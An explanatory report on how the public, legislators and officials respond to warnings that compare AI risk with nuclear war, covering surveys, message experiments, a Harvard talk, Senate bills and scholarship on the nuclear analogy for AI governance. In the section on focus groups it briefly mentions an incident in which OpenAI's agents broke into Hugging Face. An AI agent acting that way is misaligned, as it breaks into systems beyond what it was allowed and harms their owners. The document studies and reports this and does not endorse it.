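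Agreement with the same sentence has varied widely between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) collects two other results. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. The 70% may be higher than the 59% because the poll sampled voters instead of all adults, or because the answer options differed. The students' figure fits Rethink Priorities' finding that the youngest adults were the most likely to disagree, though students at one university are not typical of their age group.

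### Why some people reject the statement

To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 more Americans and asked them to explain their answers. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published in August 2023, sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and an explanation could fall into more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
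|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The first row covers about 123 people, or 11% of everyone surveyed, and only some of them objected to the nuclear comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and another called it a little extreme to compare the two. Others said pandemics and wars were more realistic dangers, or were already happening. But many in this row named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention, so they would probably have disagreed with it even if it had left out nuclear war.

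Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half said other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. This may help explain the low agreement among Harvard students, although Rethink Priorities found the difference while exploring the data and wanted a larger survey to confirm it.

Rethink Priorities suggested that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, either because people care a great deal about those threats or because they find the comparison implausible. Its survey could not show whether this was happening. Someone can disagree that AI is as serious as nuclear war and still conclude from the statement that AI is a serious risk. A person who had never thought about the subject might even become more worried while disagreeing. The reasons people gave for disagreeing may also be rationalisations, since people often don't know why they hold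 a view and might have disagreed with any sentence about extinction by AI.

A backlash would also depend on how people understood the word "alongside". Rethink Priorities thought some might read the statement as saying that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, others that the two are roughly in the same class, and others only that AI should be among the risks governments work on. The objections quoted above make sense against the first reading but have little force against the last. One person who disagreed with the CAIS statement because of AI's benefits still wrote that AI did need to be controlled, "like nuclear weapons", a comparison much like Bengio's.

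One online introduction to AI risk originally opened by saying that if civilisation is destroyed this century, the most likely cause is advanced AI. It called this a bold claim in a world with climate change, over ten thousand nuclear weapons and Vladimir Putin, which was meant to acknowledge that many people find those threats more plausible. A reader with experience of Washington complained that the line treated Putin as equivalent to the weapons and would make the writers look naive to anyone in government. The writers then deleted every mention of other threats. The complaint shows that readers can take a comparison in a way its writers never considered, but it was about tone, and mostly about Putin, so it isn't evidence that the comparison made anyone less worried about AI.

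### Whether extinction warnings raise concern

Experiments have tested warnings that AI could cause human extinction more thoroughly than comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. The largest of these experiments addressed the claim, made by Emily Bender and others, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

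Participants in each experiment read either five headlines with their opening lines or no headlines. Depending on the group, the headlines were about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated outcomes of AI on several scales.

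The existential headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The increase of 0.31 on a ten-point scale in the third experiment was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. In every group of the third experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and thought present harms more likely.

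The results on distraction were mixed. Reading about existential risk did not lower ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms, and in the first experiment it raised them by 0.18 points. In the second, it lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter if they happened. The drop was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so they could expect a few results of this size by chance, and the third experiment deserves the most weight.

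This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence against what the critics fear, because rating scales let people report high concern about everything at once. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if no reader's concern fell. The experiments also tested whole sets of headlines, so if one in the existential group had mentioned nuclear war, nobody could separate the effect of that mention from the effect of the rest.

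Johanna, an Oxford master's student, compared different tones in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In the experiment, 1,200 Americans either read one of three articles about AI catastrophe or were in a control group. All three articles explained that people might misuse powerful AI or lose control of it. One covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

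The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. But readers found it less credible, which reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance.

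If these results apply to nuclear comparisons, a comparison could make people both more afraid of AI and less trusting of the speaker, and its net effect would depend on which was stronger. The evidence is limited because there was only one article for each tone, and the articles differed in content as well as emotion. Johanna called the work "highly imperfect" and said it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

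*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) tested whether warnings move AI up people's own list of threats, which is close to the aim of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In the study, 500 people in ten groups of 50 read news articles or watched videos about AI risk. Before and after, they listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. On average, 40% put AI higher on the list afterwards or added it for the first time, ranging from 26% to 64% across groups. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

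The study probably overestimates these effects, because it had no control group and people who have just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for. Support for military involvement in AI did not rise, so the study found no sign that frightening people about AI makes them want armies to develop it, as they developed the bomb.

### The Harvard event

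On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after and matched the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

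The audience was already worried before Soares began. The median answer put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unhindered, between 40% and 60%. Afterwards the median answer was between 60% and 80%, and the average had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement with the CAIS statement had little room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

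Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their estimate of the risk. People who had heard less about the subject beforehand were more likely to change theirs. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggested that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models learn human values from human writing. But only two experts changed their estimates, so chance explains their result just as well.

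The event is weak evidence about persuasion. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and about half of those present did not complete both surveys. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Because the survey used the CAIS statement only to measure opinion, it can't show how the words "nuclear war" affected the answers.

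### Which warnings people find most compelling

Campaigners who want the public to act on AI risk have tested which warnings work best. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20–21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and chose the most and least compelling.

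Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, although they came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should start with everyday harms. They gave three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The survey tested none of these explanations. It also measured only which messages people preferred, and a message can lose to one about children's safety and still make people more worried than before. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines did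 make people more worried. With three messages per theme, one badly worded message can lower the result for the whole theme, as happened with mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues addressed the objection that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though it too was about the end of civilisation. They replied that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, the nuclear comparison has an advantage over a plain extinction warning, since it gives people something concrete to imagine. Their explanation could also count against the comparison, because a listener may notice that AI has caused no disaster like Hiroshima. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test a message that made the comparison.

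Focus groups in 2026 suggested that a concrete example can make a warning about AI more persuasive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show which passages they like. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI risk because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

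In August, Engagious replaced the three executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering. The groups in both rounds supported the proposed safety rules, and in the first round this was true whether or not participants worried about catastrophe.

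The change of example could plausibly explain the difference, but it was not the only change. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanising. The memo gives no scores, but the results suggest a problem with Musk's version of the nuclear comparison, which depends on the audience trusting an AI executive about how dangerous AI is. Listeners who discount his warning because of who he is have little reason to find it more convincing when he compares AI to nuclear weapons.

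### What an experiment on the comparison would need

No published experiment seems to have randomised whether an AI warning mentions nuclear weapons. This is surprising, because *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons as particularly common and influential in academic, policy and public debate.

Several studies come close to testing such warnings. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports survey experiments with 7,867 US adults, but the messages tested were about bias. In interviews, the institute also tried seven metaphors for AI, including an amplifier, steroids and a rigged game, but none involved nuclear weapons. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that people who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than those who read about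 it as social progress. That suggests a single image can affect opinion, but the hopeful text may have contributed as much to the difference as the frightening one. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 111 AI experts were randomly assigned to read one of four passages, including an essay by Bill Joy that warns mainly about other technologies. Each passage had only about 28 readers, so the study could have detected only a very large difference between them. Any difference would also have been hard to explain, because the passages had different authors and arguments.

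To isolate the effect of the comparison, researchers would have to keep the warning the same and change only the words about other threats. They could randomly assign people to five groups.

| Group | What it reads |
|---|---|
| No message | Nothing about AI |
| Plain warning | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| Climate comparison | The plain warning, plus "alongside pandemics and climate change" |
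| Nuclear comparison | The plain warning, plus "alongside pandemics and nuclear war" |
| Nuclear ranking | The plain warning, plus "AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons" |

Comparing responses to the plain warning and the nuclear comparison would show whether mentioning other threats helps or harms. The climate group is there because any familiar threat might have the same effect, and because many people who rejected the CAIS statement brought up climate change. The last group would test the bolder claim that Musk and Gates make.

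After reading, all participants should answer the same questions about the chances of an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one, their support for particular policies, and their trust in the speaker. Asking only whether they agree with what they read would not be enough, because fewer people might endorse the bolder sentences even if those sentences worried them more, a possibility Rethink Priorities could not rule out. A backlash would mean that people who read the nuclear comparison were less concerned about AI, or less willing to support action on it, than people who read the plain warning. The question about nuclear catastrophe would show whether the comparison makes nuclear war seem less dangerous, which none of the studies above measured.

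If 60% of people who read the plain warning support a policy, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 7,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that, while YouGov's 2023 test of a pause warning had about 330 per group. Testing whether the comparison's effect depends on whether an AI executive or a university scientist makes it would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

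The researchers should also ask the questions again several weeks later, and let some participants read a critic's reply, since a short reply cancelled the effect of a comparison in the asbestos trial. Even then, they could measure only the effect of one more warning. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns for awareness of existential risks, has asked people since December 2022 to name three likely causes of human extinction. In its early surveys, 7% and then 12% named AI or something similar. It now puts the figure for Americans at 34%. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 mostly reached people who had given the subject little thought, and a warning may have less effect on people who have heard it before.

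## How officials and policy experts respond to the comparison

No published experiment seems to have tested a nuclear comparison on people in office either. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that sent other messages to US state legislators, surveys of local officials, and the proposals of politicians who have made the comparison themselves.

### Experiments on legislators

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who run a research group on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all roughly 7,300 US state legislators. The emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI policy, with content assigned at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral information with fact sheets. A control group received information only about the think tank. Each type came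 in two versions, one about economic competition and one about ethics.

Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, they reported that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, about 128 would have responded to the fact sheets and 134 to the stories. They considered the two equally effective, which surprised them because AI is so technical. Legislators also responded as much to messages about ethics as to messages about economic competition. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and money, and in states with little experience of AI policy.

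A nuclear comparison is more like the stories than the fact sheets, so it might get a legislator's attention at least as well as an expert's briefing. But a click doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and in many offices a staff member probably clicked. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when a message about AI had less competition than it would now.

The source of a warning may matter more than its form. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two state legislatures, on subjects other than AI, in which three lobbyists gave legislators expert information about policy. The information had no detectable effect on the positions legislators took in public, but the same information did influence legislators when it came from a member of the legislature's own staff. If this holds for AI, legislators will probably discount a warning from the head of an AI company and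 take the same warning more seriously from a government colleague.

### Two surveys of local officials

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials of US counties, municipalities and townships in May and June 2022, and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and officials' general attitudes changed a good deal over the same period.

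| Share of officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| Same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| Expected AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expected it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

Their more specific expectations for 2025 to 2050 did not change significantly. In the two surveys together, 56% expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely, while 24% said they didn't know. Support for particular policies, such as stricter data privacy rules, did not change significantly either. So officials became gloomier about AI in general and keener on regulating it without clearly changing their minds about any one danger. That conclusion depends partly on how Hatz and colleagues handled the many "don't know" answers, which they counted as neutral in their main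 analysis. When they instead estimated what those officials would have said, a combined measure of AI's expected benefits fell significantly.

The surveys can't show what caused the shift. Besides ChatGPT, officials in 2023 could have heard about several other new AI products and the open letter that March asking for a six-month pause. CAIS published its statement on May 30, so some officials probably answered the second survey before they could have read it. Neither survey asked what people had read. The two surveys also sampled different people, so it is impossible to tell who changed their views or why.

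In a small experiment, Hatz and colleagues prompted a random group of officials to think about the distant future before asking them about AI's overall effect. The prompt asked them to think about children born in their community that day, some of whom might still be alive in 2100. It made no significant difference, and the group that read it was, if anything, slightly more optimistic.

The narrowing of the gap between the parties may not have lasted. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, later examined how AI became a partisan issue in state legislatures after appearing bipartisan at first.

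### The CAIS sentence in the European Parliament

On September 13, 2023, fifteen weeks after CAIS published its one-sentence statement, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, quoted it in full in her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament. She introduced it as a warning from hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts, and concluded that there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology.

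None of the measures she then proposed came from nuclear policy. She urged Parliament to adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. She wanted an international panel of scientists, companies and independent experts on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers, which would help them train more AI models. She asked companies to follow the principles of the AI Act voluntarily until it took effect.

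Von der Leyen used the CAIS statement for its authority and urgency. Her largest measure predated the statement by two years, so the statement cannot have inspired it, although it may have helped her argue for speed. She also showed that a politician can accept the statement's claim about priority without concluding that AI needs the same kind of control as nuclear weapons.

### Comparisons in Washington in 2026

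The most prominent official to make the comparison since then is CIA director John Ratcliffe. On June 30, 2026, he told a conference held by Amazon's cloud business that it would not be "misplaced" to call the abilities of the most advanced AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". According to The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach*, he also said the United States could not wait for a "risk-free approach" and had to move fast and aggressively. He was comparing AI to nuclear weapons as a source of national power that a country wants before its rivals have it. UNDEF's *Dos activos estratégicos que requieren control*, a news report republished by Argentina's defence university, connected his remark with export restrictions that the Trump administration was imposing on some of the most powerful models.

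Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, drew the opposite lesson from Ratcliffe's phrase. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that he cited it when he called on the heads of AI companies to pause development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The bill he presented on September 23 would also create a cabinet-level Department of AI, according to Maura Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

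The bill borrows from nuclear law. People who broke its ban on superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office calls similar to the penalties for "unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A new agency would monitor advanced systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also work for a ban in other countries.

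In March, three months before Ratcliffe spoke, Sanders had already drafted a bill to halt the building of new data centres, so Ratcliffe did not convert him. Like von der Leyen, Sanders seems to have had a policy first and found the comparison useful in arguing for it. The comparison also does little to determine which policy someone supports, since Ratcliffe took it as a reason to adopt AI quickly and Sanders took it as a reason to stop.

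Another Senate proposal treats a nuclear attack as something AI might help cause, rather than as a standard for judging how dangerous AI is. Semafor reported in September 2026 that the Republican senator Ted Cruz was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune on a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A senator could vote for this bill while thinking that AI is far less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

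### The remedies that the comparison suggests

Anyone who treats nuclear weapons as a model for AI policy can draw on 80 years of institutions. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz, who also worked on the surveys of local officials, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The table lists some of the main proposals and the difficulties that she and those scholars identified.

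| Nuclear practice | Proposal for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspections | An international agency that checks AI developers | Software spreads and changes faster than inspectors can follow |
| Control of uranium and plutonium | Control of the advanced chips that train large models | Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and controls on them do not stop the spread of a finished model |
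| Arms control treaties | Limits on particular military uses of AI | Military and civilian systems are hard to tell apart |
| Safety rules for nuclear power plants | Developers must show that risks stay below a set limit | Nobody can fully see how an AI system reaches its decisions |

The last row has little to do with weapons. Regulators license power plants to get electricity without accidents, while arms control exists because states fear one another. Because the word "nuclear" covers both, a person who accepts that AI is like a nuclear weapon may come to support rules designed for a power station. Those rules may suit AI better than arms control would, since most governments also want the benefits of AI. Hatz found the works on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic, while many works on an "IAEA for AI" argued that copying the agency would not work.

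Other proposals come from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, and his co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In their version, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival states would hold back from trying to dominate the world through superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. An official who thinks of AI as a problem like climate change, as von der Leyen did when she proposed her panel, would be unlikely to propose this.

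Hatz concluded that the analogy is useful even if the two technologies aren't much alike. Theories of deterrence and arms races help scholars specify how a contest over AI would differ from the Cold War. Most of the scholars she reviewed, for example, don't call the competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. Nuclear history also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and one study in the review infers that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. The same history makes bold ideas easier to discuss, because a proposal for international control of AI chips sounds less absurd when great powers once seriously considered giving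 up control of nuclear technology.

The review covers a selected group of scholars. Hatz included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations for AI, so authors who thought the comparison useless had little chance of being among the 43. The review can therefore show what the analogy does for people who already use it, but not whether they give better advice than people who start from aviation or medicine, or whether any government has acted on it.

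### Objections to nuclear weapons as a model

In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero argue that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. They point out that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can look for a clear sign of military purpose. AI offers no such sign, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI development is also spread over many countries and companies. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two. Published models are also easy to copy, while moving reactors or centrifuges across a border is hard to hide.

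Klyman and Piliero recommend rules about behaviour instead of limits on who may have the technology. The United States and China could not stop each other from building cyberweapons, but in 2015 their presidents promised not to use them to steal intellectual property. The Soviet Union and the United States kept their navies but agreed on how ships should behave near one another. Klyman and Piliero also want companies to assess the risks of a model in secure facilities before release, much as governments require for research on dangerous pathogens.

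Klyman and Piliero still see some useful parallels in nuclear history. Making a bomb and training an advanced model both need scarce physical materials, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power. During the Cold War the Americans shared locks that prevent unauthorised use of warheads with the Soviet Union, and Klyman and Piliero think the two leading AI powers could share safety technology too. According to a study of such exchanges cited in Hatz's review, more complex technology requires more trust between the two sides, because each may reveal secrets in explaining it.

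The argument about diffusion is strong against proposals to inspect AI or stop it from spreading, but it doesn't count against the claim that AI is the greater risk, because a hazard that is harder to contain may be more dangerous for that reason.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), says that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack invites the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. AI is already causing gradual harm through disinformation and political polarisation, and CISAC suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison because the effects of nuclear winter would spread from one system to another in ways that are hard to predict.

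This criticism has some merit, since mutual sabotage and a permanent ban both fit a single decisive moment better than gradual damage. But others who used the comparison did not think this way. Von der Leyen, for example, proposed a law, a scientific panel and voluntary commitments in the same speech. Nobody has measured whether hearing the comparison makes officials more inclined to extreme policies. CISAC's own alternative is also a nuclear comparison, so it seems to object to the choice of nuclear event more than to nuclear comparisons in general.

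Hatz replies to critics of the analogy that finding out where it fails is useful. Researchers who studied the IAEA concluded that inspectors could not track software the way they track uranium, and many of these researchers turned to chips, which are physical and have a concentrated supply chain. One of the studies she reviewed found that the remaining problems of verification might be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already solved, if work on the methods starts early. Nuclear history also weakens the common hope that secrecy could give an AI project a long lead in which to do safety research. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, despite its tight security, and one study concluded that an AI project could not count on secrecy for such a lead.

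I find this convincing for researchers, who have time to check each similarity.

 

The comparison is less convincing to a minister or senator who hears it in passing, because one sentence leaves out the differences that make comparing the two risks useful. There is also no agreement on the risk itself. Governments could see what they were dealing with after Hiroshima, but forecasters who argued about AI for four months in 2022 barely persuaded one another.

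### Do company leaders gain from alarm?

Many critics suspect that the heads of AI companies compare their products to nuclear weapons because the comparison benefits them. Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, gives the fullest version of this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He recounts that American cigarette companies decided in 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and that other industries copied them. AI companies, he argues, adopted a new strategy of talking about future catastrophe, which made present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and let the companies present themselves as the only people able to control the technology.

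As evidence, he notes that executives including Musk signed the call for a pause in March 2023, but none of them paused. He adds that the Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society, yet two years later von der Leyen was quoting the CAIS statement. A few seconds after that, he writes, she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had adopted, and some months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He concedes that a secret agreement among executives is unlikely and thinks they noticed that the story worked.

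The speech supports him less than he suggests. Von der Leyen mentioned the voluntary rules more than 300 words after the quotation, and in between she asked Parliament to adopt the AI Act "as soon as possible". Another possible explanation for the change between 2021 and 2023 is that AI improved a great deal in those two years. The failure to pause is better evidence, but it does not prove that the signatories were lying. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee whom Common Dreams quoted in September 2026, said that AI developers do believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said they carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible companies would otherwise develop it first. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have said they would support slowing down if others did too.

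The strongest evidence against the theory that executives warn of catastrophe to avoid regulation is that legislators have cited their warnings to argue for it. The first finding in the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. The office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, lists statements by Musk, Hassabis and Amodei as reasons for it. A halt to new data centres would be expensive for the executives' companies, and the later bill would forbid the product that several of them are trying to build.

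Alarm could still help the companies if it leads to a milder law. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the text of the Senate bill on biological and nuclear threats before its publication. That bill appears narrower than Sanders's, and a company could reasonably prefer it. But commenting on a draft is normal for any industry, and is little evidence of why executives gave their warnings.

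Sanders's use of the warnings depends on whether they are sincere. He told his audience that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity, and an admission is persuasive because it seems to go against the speaker's interest. If Kayser-Bril is right, the warnings don't go against the speakers' interests and deserve no extra weight. Speeches cannot settle which of them is right, because a sincere executive and a calculating one would give the same speech. Executives' positions on binding rules would be better evidence, especially on rules that would cost their own companies money.
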